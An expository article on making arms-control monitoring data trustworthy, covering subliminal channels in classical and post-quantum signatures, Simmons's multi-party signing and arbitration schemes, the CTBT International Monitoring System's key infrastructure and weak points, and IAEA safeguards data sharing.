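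Even a single detectable bit can reveal a secret, because the device can be programmed to send it at a particular time. A missile sensor that fails on record 413 could mean silo 413. With 8,640 records a day, the timing of one failure can carry about 13 bits. The host would notice the failure but might not understand it until too late. For a secret as short as a location, the agreement should require the host to delay and group the results so that the inspector can't tell which record failed.

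### What post-quantum signatures can hide

The move to post-quantum signatures makes the problem worse. Galteland and Gjøsteen (2019), in *Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes*, searched the schemes submitted to NIST for hidden channels and found one in the family that became ML-DSA. Idrassi (2026), in *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding*, calculated that channel's exact capacity in the final standard. Idrassi also modified an existing ML-DSA program to hide chosen data in its signatures, which unmodified software accepted as valid. The inspector needs part of the private key to read the data.

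| Scheme | Signature size | Hidden data per signature | Hidden data per day at 8,640 signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdDSA, common version | 64 bytes | about 31 bytes | 272 kilobytes |
| ML-DSA, smallest | 2,420 bytes | 2,272 bytes | 19.6 megabytes |
| ML-DSA, medium | 3,309 bytes | 3,168 bytes | 27.4 megabytes |
| ML-DSA, largest | 4,627 bytes | 4,448 bytes | 38.4 megabytes |

Even the smallest version can use over 90 per cent of its signature to carry hidden data. The seismic station produces 3,600 bytes of ground motion data every ten seconds, and the signature could carry more than 1,800 bytes of hidden data in the same time. If the device signs each record with both an old and a new algorithm, it can use the hidden channels in both signatures.

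ML-DSA has a deterministic mode, but as with EdDSA, the host can't check from outside that the device is using it. Sharing the choice of random numbers between host and device is also harder, because an ML-DSA signer normally discards several attempts before it finds one that is safe to publish. The host can't easily tell an honest discard from one the device made because the signature didn't carry the intended hidden message.

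SLH-DSA, the signature standard that relies only on hash functions, can also carry hidden messages. Each signature begins with a value that the device should produce by a secret calculation, but the host can't verify that it did. In the smallest version, the device can choose at least 16 bytes per signature, and the inspector can read them without the private key. A device that creates its own key pair may be able to hide more. *jpeg resistance of various post-quantum signature schemes* (2025), a post on a Bitcoin developers' mailing list, points out that with simple hash-based signatures, someone who chooses the public key can place chosen data in a signature.

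Some schemes based on systems of quadratic equations looked more promising because they allow exactly one valid signature per message, but Hartl found that cryptographers had already broken all of them. The repaired versions add random choices, and the schemes Hartl examined could hide between 12 and 128 bits per signature.

Recent research has done more to measure these leaks than to close them. Idrassi's paper describes how to embed the data and how much fits. *Subliminal Channels in CRYSTALS-Kyber Key-Encapsulation Mechanism and Their Use in Quantum-Resistant TLS* (Román, Arjona and Baturone, 2025) proposes countermeasures, but for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. It describes three hidden channels that can carry 2 to 34 bytes each time a secure connection begins. A station that sends only readable data can avoid those channels by leaving out the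 key exchange.

For now, handing over old private keys may be the most practical check on ML-DSA in its deterministic mode, although it detects leaks only after they happen.

An older kind of hash-based signature could prevent the leak. Before installation, the device creates a separate one-time key for every record it will sign and combines the keys in a hash tree, whose final hash is the public key. Record 413 must then use key 413. If the hash function is secure and the parties leave out the random value that standard versions add, the device can't find a second valid signature for the same record. As with the list of secret numbers, the device could hide in its signatures only what it knew when it made the keys.

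A tree with 2<sup>25</sup> keys would last the station more than ten years and produce signatures of about 2 kilobytes. But two signatures from the same one-time key can let the host forge a third, which is another reason the record counter has to survive power cuts.

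## Proving a violation to third parties

### A record the inspector could have forged

An inspector that installs the private key itself can trust the station's signatures, but third parties need not, because the inspector can forge records with a copy of the key. Suppose the ground first moves down, as in an earthquake, and the toy station signs −18. The inspector can write a record with +18 instead and sign it with its copy. The forged record's signature is 30, the same one the station would have produced after a real explosion, so no later test can tell the forgery from a genuine record.

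The inspector's ability to forge records also helps a guilty host. If the host tests a weapon and the inspector publishes the signed record, the host can call the record a forgery. The inspector can't disprove this, because everyone knows the inspector could have forged it.

According to Simmons, how much this matters depends on what the inspector plans to do. An inspector that would respond to a violation by leaving the treaty only has to convince itself. The United States responded this way in 1962, when it resumed atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium. An inspector that wants to appeal to the United Nations or NATO has to convince others.

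States have dismissed true evidence as forged. In October 1962 the US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile bases in Cuba. According to Time's *United Nations*, the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, reminded the Council that Stevenson had shown it questionable photographs before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A Soviet telegram in the Wilson Center's digital archive calls the Cuban pictures fabrications by American intelligence.

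Evidence can also be forged. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that documents about uranium from Niger, which the US government had used to justify invading Iraq, were fakes. It had compared their form, contents and signatures with other correspondence, according to Inter Press Service. Such comparisons don't always establish whether a document is genuine. ElBaradei (2008) reported in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that Iran called all the documents about its alleged weapons studies fabricated or forged, but conceded that some of the names in them were correct.

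### Three signing devices in one borehole

In Simmons's remedy, the host, the inspector and one or more arbiters each build a signing device. An arbiter is an outside party that would judge a dispute. Each party keeps its private key secret and gives the others its public key. Every record passes through all the devices in turn.

In a toy version, all three public keys use the exponent 3. The inspector's device has the modulus 33 and the private exponent 7, the host's has 51 and 11, and the arbiter's has 85 and 43.

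1. The inspector's device raises the record's hash, 6, to the 7th power and divides by 33, leaving 30.
2. The host's device raises 30 to the 11th power and divides by 51, leaving 21.
3. The arbiter's device raises 21 to the 43rd power and divides by 85, leaving 81.

Anyone can check the 81 by working backwards. The cube of 81 leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 85, the cube of 21 leaves 30 when divided by 51, and the cube of 30 leaves 6 when divided by 33. To forge a record, the host would need the exponents 7 and 43, and the inspector would need 11 and 43.

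Each device needs its own connection to the sensor's digital output and should sign a record only if it matches that output. Otherwise, if the inspector's device fed a false measurement into the chain, the other two would sign it too.

### Pooled and published keys

Parties can misuse their keys by secretly pooling them to forge a record, or by publishing them so that others could have forged it.

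| Who cheats | Can they forge by pooling their keys? | Who can forge if they publish their keys? | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | Inspector and arbiter together | The host can disown a record only by accusing both |
| Inspector | No | Host and arbiter together | The inspector has to rely on the arbiter's honesty |
| Arbiter | No | Host and inspector together | Small, because these two are opponents |
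| Host and arbiter (all but the inspector) | No | Inspector alone | The inspector knows which records are genuine but can't prove it |
| Inspector and arbiter | No | Host alone | The host can invent quiet ground |
| Host and inspector | No | Arbiter alone | Everything depends on the arbiter's honesty |
| All three | Yes | Anyone | The signatures prove nothing |

The host and the inspector are each safe from forgery as long as they protect their own key, even if the arbiter secretly helps the other side. Without the arbiter's device, a host facing exposure could publish its key, claim the key had leaked earlier, and accuse the inspector of forging the record. Adding the arbiter's device as a third means the host must also accuse the arbiter.

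The choice of arbiter is important because the host's accusation that the arbiter conspired with the inspector has to sound implausible to outsiders. If NATO had been the arbiter, the Soviet Union could easily have accused it of helping the United States. With three arbiters, one from each of two rival alliances and one from a neutral state, the host would have to claim that all three had joined the plot.

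In Simmons's worst case for the inspector, everyone else conspires against it. The inspector would still know the truth but couldn't persuade outsiders. The single-key design puts the inspector in that position from the start.

### Why not one key made together?

Simmons and his colleagues first considered a single key to which all three parties contributed. The contributions could be combined by exclusive or, for example, which makes each digit of the key 1 if an odd number of the contributions have a 1 in that place. If the host enters 0110, the inspector 1010 and the arbiter 0101, the key is 1001. No party can work out the key from its own contribution alone.

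The logic was sound, but the parties would have had trouble trusting the equipment. A machine that combines the contributions holds the complete key, and whoever builds it could make it ignore two of the contributions or leak the key.

A device that generates its own key, as Baldwin recommends, has the same problem. If the inspector built it, outsiders have only the inspector's word that it kept no copy of the key. Baldwin assumes a single user and warns that several users would make the situation much more complicated.

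Newer methods can produce a joint signature without assembling the key. For example, the parties can split the toy private exponent, 7, into shares of 12, 9 and 6. Their sum, 27, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 20. Three devices each raise the hash, 6, to the power of their own share and divide by 33, which leaves remainders of 3, 24 and 27. The product of these remainders, divided by 33, leaves 30, the same signature that the whole key would produce.

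However, whoever chose the primes 3 and 11 can still work out the full exponent. The parties can use cryptographic methods to choose the primes jointly, but each then has to trust a complicated procedure and a shared algorithm. With separate devices, each party can rely on its own algorithm and machine.

Separate devices have drawbacks too. Three of the smallest ML-DSA signatures take 7,260 bytes, while a single joint signature would take 2,420. The host has to certify two foreign devices instead of one. Each private key also sits close to a rival's hardware, which might pick up radio emissions from the signing calculation, so every device needs its own shielded, tamper-protected case.

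### Testing the 1988 claims

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons's 1988 paper, calls this design "a complete technical solution" that followed nearly two decades of work. The paper claims that the design has four properties.

Every party can read the measurements and check all the signatures, so nobody has to keep any part of the measurements secret from any participant at any time. But there are now two foreign devices that could hide messages in their signatures, so the host needs both to use a scheme with exactly one valid signature per record, like the RSA in the toy chain.

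The paper also claims that an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. The table supports this if the algorithms are sound and the keys stay secret. But three devices that share one sensor are no better protected against swapped wires than a single device, because all three would sign the false record.

The third property is that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic. According to the paper, "two or more" authentication channels are enough, but with only two, a host that publishes its key can leave the inspector unable to convince outsiders that the data are authentic. Three channels prevent this if outsiders trust the arbiter.

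A party can also switch off its own device. This doesn't affect older records, but it stops new ones in a chain that needs every signature. Accidental breakdowns have the same effect. If each device works 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about 11 days a year.

The devices could sign side by side instead of in a chain, so that if one fails the others can continue. If any two signatures were enough, the station would lack a valid record for less than three hours a year with the same devices. But any two parties could then forge a record, so the host and the arbiter could deceive outsiders about a test. The inspector can protect itself by rejecting any record that lacks its own signature.

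A better rule would require all three signatures unless a device has failed. The failed device's owner would have to replace it within a fixed time and could not dispute a record because that device's signature was missing. Records made before the replacement would be weaker evidence, just as they would be if the device's key had been published. If the host's device has failed, the inspector and the arbiter could forge a record together, and the host can accuse them of doing so.

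The last property is that arbiters can be "logically persuaded" that the data are authentic. They can repeat the calculations themselves, but they need genuine copies of the public keys. The parties should deposit those copies before monitoring starts, or the host could later deny that a key was its own. Even then, the signatures prove only where the record came from. Seismologists still have to decide whether the ground motion came from an explosion, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any action against itself.

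### Arbitration without unproven mathematics

Authentication codes with arbitration extend the codes that need no computational assumption so that anyone who might cheat, including the inspector, has to guess. *A Cartesian Product Construction for Unconditionally Secure Authentication Codes that Permit Arbitration* (Simmons, 1990) gives the smallest example, which uses eight code numbers to send one bit. A seismic station could use it to report whether the ground first moved up or down. The numbers 1 to 4 always mean "up" and 5 to 8 always mean "down", so the host can read the report.

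1. The inspector chooses two numbers that it will accept as "up" (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4). It chooses two for "down" in the same way from 5 to 8. It tells only the arbiter.
2. The arbiter picks one number from each pair at random and loads them into the station, keeping them secret from the inspector and the host.
3. The station sends the number for the direction it measured.
4. In a dispute, the arbiter certifies only the numbers it loaded.

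Suppose the inspector accepts 1 or 2 as "up" and 5 or 6 as "down", and the arbiter loads 2 and 5. Each attempt to cheat listed in the table then succeeds with probability one half, however much computing power the cheater has.

| Attempt to cheat | Why it works half the time |
|---|---|
| The host sends a number before the station has sent anything | The inspector accepts four of the eight numbers |
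| The host intercepts the 2 and sends a "down" number instead | The inspector accepts two of the four "down" numbers, and the 2 gives no clue which |
| The inspector invents an "up" report before receiving anything | The arbiter will certify either 1 or 2, and the inspector doesn't know which |
| The inspector receives the 5 but claims to have received "up" | The 5 gives no clue whether the arbiter loaded 1 or 2 |
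| Someone who knows the station's 2 and 5 sends a number that the inspector will accept but the arbiter will reject | The inspector's other "up" number could be 1 or 4, and its other "down" number could be 6 or 7 |

The last trick would let a sender disown its own message. A host that had extracted the 2 and the 5 could do worse by sending a false report that the arbiter would certify, so the station still needs tamper protection.

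One chance in two is far too high for a treaty, and simply repeating the code doesn't solve the problem. If the station sent 256 numbers, each from a separate copy of the code, a sender could change one and still have an even chance of disowning the report. The arbiter can prevent this by certifying any report in which at least 192 numbers match. The sender would then have to change at least 65 numbers and have the inspector accept them all, a chance of one in 2<sup>65</sup>. To invent a report, an inspector would have to guess at least 192 numbers correctly, a chance of less than one in 2<sup>48</sup>.

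The 256 numbers take up 96 bytes, 50% more than an elliptic-curve signature. That is practical for a sensor whose output is just yes or no, but protecting every bit of the seismometer's full data this way would take about 276 kilobytes for each second of ground motion. *Practical proven secure authentication with arbitration* notes that the parties can't safely reuse the secret numbers in such codes, so every message needs new ones. Codes designed for longer messages are more efficient. Taylor's *Near Optimal Unconditionally Secure Authentication* describes one that needs at most about a third more secret data per message than the theoretical minimum when used for many messages.

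The inspector accepts either of two numbers for each direction, so a rigged station could hide one bit in each choice between them, or 256 bits in a full report. Once the inspector has the report, the arbiter could let the host check for this by revealing the numbers it had loaded for the reported direction. The arbiter must keep the numbers for the other direction secret, or the inspector could use them to invent a contrary report.

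In this code the arbiter knows every number that the inspector will accept, so the arbiter could forge any report. Simmons acknowledges that the two sides no longer have to trust each other but must trust the arbiter completely. Brickell and Stinson later removed this requirement by using several arbiters, but their scheme needs much more secret data. Taylor's scheme also protects against a dishonest arbiter.

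Anyone can check a digital signature, but only an arbiter with secret information can judge a report protected by an arbitrated authentication code. Members of the Security Council would have to trust the arbiter's ruling. A yes-or-no sensor could attach both to each report, so that outsiders can check the signature now and the arbiter can still settle a dispute if someone breaks the signature algorithm.

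## The nuclear test-ban monitoring network

The largest working system of signed, readable monitoring data serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's International Monitoring System already runs provisionally and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. CTBTO (2026), the body in Vienna preparing for the treaty to take effect, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is not yet in force because nine specific states, including the United States, Russia and China, must still ratify it.

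| Type of facility | What it monitors | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
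| Laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The certified numbers come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An infrasound station in Antarctica brought the total to 308 on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. A certified station has met the technical requirements but may since have broken down. In 2025, CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to.

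In the test-ban network, every member state is an inspector and many are also hosts, whereas the borehole design of the 1970s had one inspector and one host. The host's own institutions often run the stations. For example, the university in Fairbanks operates the new Antarctic station and 21 others, and its monitoring centre also works for the US government.

All member states can get the raw data as well as the analyses. They need both because each state, not the organisation in Vienna, has to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. Coxhead and Jepsen (2009), in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, contrast this with nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA assesses the evidence and reports to its members.

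### Why a network of 188 states needs public keys

Sandia's engineers were working on the network's security while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. In May 1996, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for monitoring by many states.

MACs would suit such a network badly. If all 188 states shared one secret key for each station, any of them, including the host, could forge that station's data. Giving each state its own key for each of the 321 stations would prevent this but require 60,348 secret keys. Every record would also need 188 MACs, or about 1,500 bytes at 8 bytes each. With digital signatures, the network needs only 321 key pairs and one signature per record.

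A second Sandia paper that year, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), also recommended authenticating the commands sent to stations and protecting the sensors against tampering. It recommended that stations keep a short-term copy of their data and that national data centres be able to substitute for the data centre in Vienna. It further recommended that several parties share control of the keys and that two people work together on each bulletin of detected events.

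The paper left two problems open. The data centre in Vienna might be a single point of failure, and the negotiators had not agreed on which threats the network had to withstand. Craft, also at Sandia, had raised the second problem in February 1996 and proposed a list of four threats to the system as a whole. Without agreed threats, nobody can say when a station is secure enough, because a lock that keeps out vandals won't keep out the state that owns the building. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (1997) set out requirements for managing the keys and a public-key design to meet them.

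Putting the recommendations into practice was slow. Authentication had been "problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers had not received detailed specifications, according to Herrington, Rembold and colleagues in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*. Sandia tested equipment for the US stations in a simulated station and then rehearsed each certification visit. The tests included power failures, loss of the GPS time signal and a remote change of keys.

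### One record on its way to Vienna

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how a station signs its data, and CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes the route they take. A few seconds of ground motion from a primary seismic station travel as follows:

1. The seismometer produces a varying voltage. A digitiser turns it into numbers and adds the time from GPS.
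2. The station packs the numbers into a block, or frame, in a format called CD-1.1. The data stream also reports whether anyone has opened the vault or cabinet.
3. The station hashes the data with SHA-2, a standard hash function, and signs the hash with ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA. It attaches the signature to the frame and leaves the measurements readable.
4. A small dish sends the frame to a geostationary satellite, which relays it to a ground hub. A land line carries it from there to Vienna.
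5. The data centre looks up the station's public key and verifies the signature. National data centres can do the same with their own copies.
6. Software compares the signals from different stations and works out which came from the same event.

Member states receive automatic lists of events after one, four and six hours, and a list reviewed by analysts within two days.

Some frames reach a connection point on the main network over links that states run themselves. Ten states run more than 70 such links. A state that carries another state's data can read them but cannot change them without invalidating the signature. Some backup routes use encrypted connections, but the encryption protects the data only in transit.

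Radionuclide stations report by email because they measure samples instead of a continuous signal. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes how Sandia signed these messages using S/MIME, a standard for signed email that ordinary mail software already supported.

If a signature fails the check, the data centre does not use the data to detect events. This keeps forged data out of the analysis, but a bad signature then has much the same effect as a cut cable. A host could take a station out of the analysis for an hour by corrupting the station's signatures and blaming faulty equipment. The network therefore has to treat repeated failures as seriously as missing data.

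### Who vouches for a station's key

Vienna and the member states need to know that a public key belongs to a particular station, so a central authority signs each station's key, as with the later Sandia item monitors. The signed key is called a *certificate*.

The fullest account of how such an authority came about is Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*. They describe a worldwide monitoring organisation without naming it, but the details fit the test-ban network. The project began in 1999, the sensors monitor the air, the oceans and the ground, and the certificate software came from the British company Baltimore Technologies. The CTBTO still has certificates issued by UniCERT, a Baltimore product.

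In the system described, a team at the station generates the key pair. Observers on site sign a message containing the public key and send it to the key management centre. Several operators there check the message, and the authority issues a certificate only if enough of them approve. If three of five operators must approve, two corrupt operators cannot get a false key certified, but three who refuse to cooperate can block a genuine one.

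The designers had considered enforcing this rule mathematically, by splitting the authority's private key among the operators. They found no practical way to do it with their chosen signature algorithm, and some splitting schemes of the time had a flaw that let two colluding members forge a signature. They therefore enforced the rule through software and procedures. But the complete private key still exists in one place, and whoever controls it could ignore the vote.

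Politics influenced the choice of algorithm. RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them, and several governments did not want an organisation acting for them to spread encryption technology around the world. They preferred DSA, whose keys are meant only for signing. That choice left room for hidden messages in the signatures, which RSA can prevent by allowing exactly one valid signature per record.

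The authority publishes its certificates in a directory, along with lists of those it has revoked. The lists record the dates when each certificate was valid. Without those dates, someone checking a record from 2015 could not tell whether the station's key was still valid when the station signed it.

A key was meant to last at least five years. To replace it, the station generates a new key pair, signs the request for a new certificate with its old key, and keeps using the old key until the certificate arrives. Some equipment cannot store two key pairs, so it has to switch to the new pair immediately, and nobody can authenticate its data until the new certificate is ready.

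Host states now supply some of the people who do this work. In April 2026, CTBTO taught operators nominated by member states to generate key pairs and to request and install certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. The 2014 design has the key pair generated inside a security token, a small device that protects the private key. The observers are important because an operator working alone could instead generate the pair on an ordinary laptop, keep a copy and request a certificate for it. A standard certificate request proves that the sender has the private key, but not that the sender has the only copy.

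### Commands to the stations

Vienna can order a station to calibrate its instruments, measure a detector's background or replace its keys, and a forger could do harm with any of these orders. Calibration feeds a test signal into the instrument, so a false order at the right moment could spoil the record of an explosion. A false order to replace keys would make the station sign with a key that has no certificate, and its data would fail the signature check until somebody repaired the station.

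Commands therefore carry signatures too. The station checks each signature against the certificates of the people allowed to issue that command and ignores the command if the check fails. According to Sandia National Laboratories, even a technician who logs in remotely to work on the station must be authenticated.

The station also has to check that the sender's certificate has not been revoked. Some stations cannot check this over the network and rely on a stored list, so they might accept commands sent under a revoked certificate. The designers wanted to require more than one person to send the same command, but Crawford and Chadwick report that this was not yet working when they wrote. Meanwhile, the designers limited how many stations any one person could command.

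### Checking a record against the rest of the network

A valid signature doesn't protect against a false signal fed into the digitiser, so analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations.

Suppose data from three foreign stations show that an explosion occurred at exactly 12:00, 400 kilometres from a station run by the host. Seismic waves travel through the upper mantle at about 8 kilometres a second, so the host's station should record them about 50 seconds later. If its signed record shows quiet ground at that time, either the instrument was faulty or somebody tampered with the signal.

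Replaying an old recording is risky even during quiet periods. Storms at sea shake the ground faintly over large regions, and neighbouring stations record the same rise and fall. A recording from last week would show last week's storm, so it might not match what neighbouring stations are recording now. A forger who wanted to frame another state for a test that never took place would have to add matching signals at stations in several countries.

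This check works without cryptography, so a host cannot defeat it by stealing a private key. The network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no station. States can also use data from satellites and from the many seismometers outside the network.

Comparison works best for large explosions, which many stations record. A small or muffled explosion may be clear only at the nearest station, which is likely to be in the country that carried it out. The signature and the protection of the sensor matter most then, because there may be no second record for comparison.

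### Weak points

Sandia engineers Campbell, Craft and Snyder note that designers of remote monitoring systems generally assume the adversary is a legitimate user. At a test-ban station, that user may have the keys to the building. Switches send an alarm when someone opens the vault or cabinet, but operators often have good reason to open them. In 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support, remotely or on site. Staff can compare an alarm with the maintenance schedule, but a dishonest operator could use a scheduled visit to connect something to the sensor cable.

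Tampering with data before it is signed is easier when the signing device is far from the sensor. The aim was to sign as close to the sensor as possible, but Crawford and Chadwick report that this was impractical at some stations deep underground or under the sea. Some remote devices could not even produce a standard certificate request, so observers had to collect the public key on site and vouch for it themselves. Signatures protect well against attacks on the communication links, but the sensors need physical protection, which is harder to maintain for decades at a remote site.

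CTBTO also calibrates stations against reference instruments, which can reveal an altered sensor but not a hidden switch.

Missing data are a more common problem. In 2025 the communications network was available 96.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 99.5 per cent. Spread evenly, the downtime would be about 12 days per site. CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, and without those sites the figure was 99.6 per cent. CTBTO also lists rodent damage to cables as a cause of lost data.

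The treaty makes each host pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, and some developing countries struggle to do so. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs, and stations in Indonesia and Kazakhstan resumed operation in 2025. Because a lack of money can interrupt a station's data, a gap alone is weak evidence of cheating, and a dishonest host can use the same explanation for data it withholds.

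Even a fully certified part of the network can have long gaps in coverage. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified by the end of 2025, but one at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean needed its undersea cable repaired. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports that the repair in 2026 gave the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

The signature algorithms are also ageing. The organisation that Crawford and Chadwick describe originally reserved 40 bytes in each frame for a signature, enough for the two 160-bit numbers that DSA then produced. The 2014 Sandia slides list ECDSA as specified in the 2000 edition of the US standard. Like other elliptic-curve signatures, ECDSA will eventually need a post-quantum replacement. The smallest signature from ML-DSA, one such replacement, would need about 60 times the original 40 bytes.

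CTBTO is replacing the certificate system. Its tender of April 2026, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services*, covers new software, secure hardware for the keys, the transfer of existing certificates and support until the end of 2031. CTBTO's *Deadline Extension No. 2 and Clarifications No. 2 to RFP 2025-0057/MOGAPI* (2026) gave companies until 15 June to bid. The draft contract required the contractor to finish the replacement by 31 October 2026, only four and a half months later.

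Only bidders who sign a non-disclosure agreement can see the technical requirements, so the public cannot tell whether the new system will support post-quantum signatures. Secrecy may make an attack harder to plan, but member states rely on this system to check the data for themselves, so they have good reason to ask which algorithms it supports. A new authority also won't be enough by itself, because the digitisers and computers at about 300 stations must support the new algorithm too, and some may need to be replaced.

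Sharing the data limits the damage if an old algorithm is broken, because national data centres that kept the records they originally received can check a suspicious later version against them.

### MACs and signatures for on-site inspections

Once the treaty is in force, a member state can request an inspection of the place where it suspects a test. Up to 40 inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. The data from their instruments would also need protection against alteration, but the inspectors would bring the equipment themselves.

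In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data Received From*, Mukhortova and Afonin compare two ways to protect readings sent from an inspector's tablet to the inspection team's server. They are HMAC, a common type of message authentication code (MAC) built from a hash function, and ECDSA, a digital signature scheme. HMAC was faster in their test on a desktop computer and needs no certificates, but an inspector who signs a reading cannot later deny having done so. They recommend HMAC with frequent key changes for large volumes of routine data, and signatures for critical evidence.

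This is reasonable for catching transmission errors and interference by outsiders, but inspectors may not know which readings are critical until later. An ordinary reading from the second day could become important when the team finds radioactive gas on the twentieth. If only a MAC protects that reading, the inspected state can say that the inspectors made it up, because they hold the key. The team could avoid this with little extra work by hashing each day's readings together, signing the result and giving the inspected state a copy.

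Speed is also less of an obstacle than it once was. Crawford and Chadwick found that checking large numbers of signatures put a considerable load on the data centre in the early 2000s. An ordinary computer can now check thousands of signatures a second. If the 110 certified stations that send data continuously each had ten sensors, and each sensor's data carried a new signature every ten seconds, the centre in Vienna would have to check 110 signatures a second.

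Mukhortova and Afonin also suggest signatures that only chosen parties, such as CTBTO's servers and the inspected state, can verify. These signatures suit an inspection better than they suit the permanent network, because inspectors may work near sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing. But evidence that outsiders cannot verify is of limited use in a public dispute.

### Why ground motion is easy to share

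A host state reveals little by sharing seismic data. The waves from a large explosion cross its borders anyway, and foreign instruments record them. Most of what a station records is earthquakes, mining and weather, which few states want to keep secret. Seismologists already shared such data for research, and the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* commits the parties to exchange it internationally.

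Hosts also benefit from the network. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings, and research institutions had contracts for free access to selected data. A host that cut off its station would lose some goodwill and might weaken its neighbours' tsunami warnings, even if nobody suspected it of testing a weapon.

The treaty bans a single activity that usually produces large physical effects, so the network needs only a few kinds of measurement, but identifying a test still takes detailed data. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, the network reports around 100 events a day, nearly all of them harmless. If a station sent only "explosion" or "no explosion", states would have no way to settle a disagreement about an event. With the full record, each state can repeat the analysis using its own methods.

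Radionuclide data are somewhat more sensitive because nuclear power stations and factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so a sample can reveal something about a host's lawful industry. Member states accept this because analysts must know the normal background before they can recognise xenon from a test.

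## Nuclear safeguards: encrypted data and shared instruments

Nuclear safeguards instruments monitor the nuclear industry from inside, whereas a xenon sample gives only indirect evidence of its activity. The instruments film fuel stores, weigh uranium and measure radiation at working plants, and the IAEA encrypts much of the data. The host here is both the state and the company that operates the plant, and neither has a general right to read the data.

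### What the instruments send to Vienna

Safeguards start with the operator declaring how much nuclear material it holds, which inspectors check by counting, weighing and measuring. Between visits, the IAEA monitors with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Some instruments transmit their data, while others store it until an inspector arrives.

Routine remote monitoring began in 1997. By 2010, 140 camera systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems were sending data to Vienna, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), and the agency thought the total might double within five years. A leaflet of IAEA figures from about 2021, on the American Nuclear Society's website, lists 137 remotely monitored facilities, about a tenth of the 1,314 facilities and other locations then under safeguards.

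Remote monitoring is still growing. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). It also relies on remote transmission at Ukraine's central store for spent fuel, on the Chornobyl site. Software now helps inspectors review pictures from seven facilities in Canada.

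The electronic seal the IAEA has used for years works much like Sandia's item monitors, with a fibre loop that can be more than a kilometre long. The seal sends a light pulse around the loop about eight times a second, so an intruder would have only about an eighth of a second to cut the fibre and splice in a bypass. It records every opening and closing. By mid-2025 a successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was in use at eight facilities in four states. "Asymmetric" suggests it uses public-key cryptography.

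The IAEA's 2011 handbook divides the data into three kinds. All of them need protection against forgery, but the need for secrecy varies.

| Kind of data | Examples | What needs encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Verification data | Pictures, seal status, radiation counts | Many of them, especially exact measurements |
| Technical data | Battery level, temperature, tamper alarms | Signs of a weakness, until someone repairs it |
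| Control data | Clock settings, camera focus, commands to run a test | Settings that reveal how the instrument works, such as what triggers a camera |

Technical data can be sensitive. For example, an operator who knew that an instrument's backup battery had failed could disable the instrument by cutting the main power. The message reporting the failure is harmless once the battery has been repaired.

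The IAEA reports that its cameras, seals and detectors were over 99.9 per cent available in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from the number of failures per use of a system, so the figure isn't comparable with the test-ban network's 96.6 per cent, which is based on time. Even when the equipment works, the agency may not get the data, as happened when Iran withheld recordings.

### When a state may see the data

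The IAEA's general rule is that states should not receive detailed data from its equipment. It makes exceptions case by case, with the approval of the head of its safeguards department, and only if sharing doesn't compromise its ability to reach independent conclusions. In 2009 it introduced an automated procedure for such cases:

1. The operator or the state's nuclear authority sends the IAEA an encrypted declaration.
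2. The IAEA's computer decrypts it and checks the keys, the configuration and the quality of the data.
3. If the declaration passes, the computer sends the authority the relevant data that the IAEA holds for that facility.

The order matters because the operator has to commit to its figures before it can see the IAEA's. For the same reason, the agency wants declarations to have a timestamp and a signature that the operator can't later disown.

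States have some rights over data they can't read. An IAEA policy on remote monitoring entitles a state to know what kind of information leaves its territory and to insist on suitable encryption. Additional protocols, which give the IAEA wider access in many states, also oblige it to protect industrial and commercial secrets. These rights mainly protect the state against outsiders and don't let it confirm that a camera sends only pictures.

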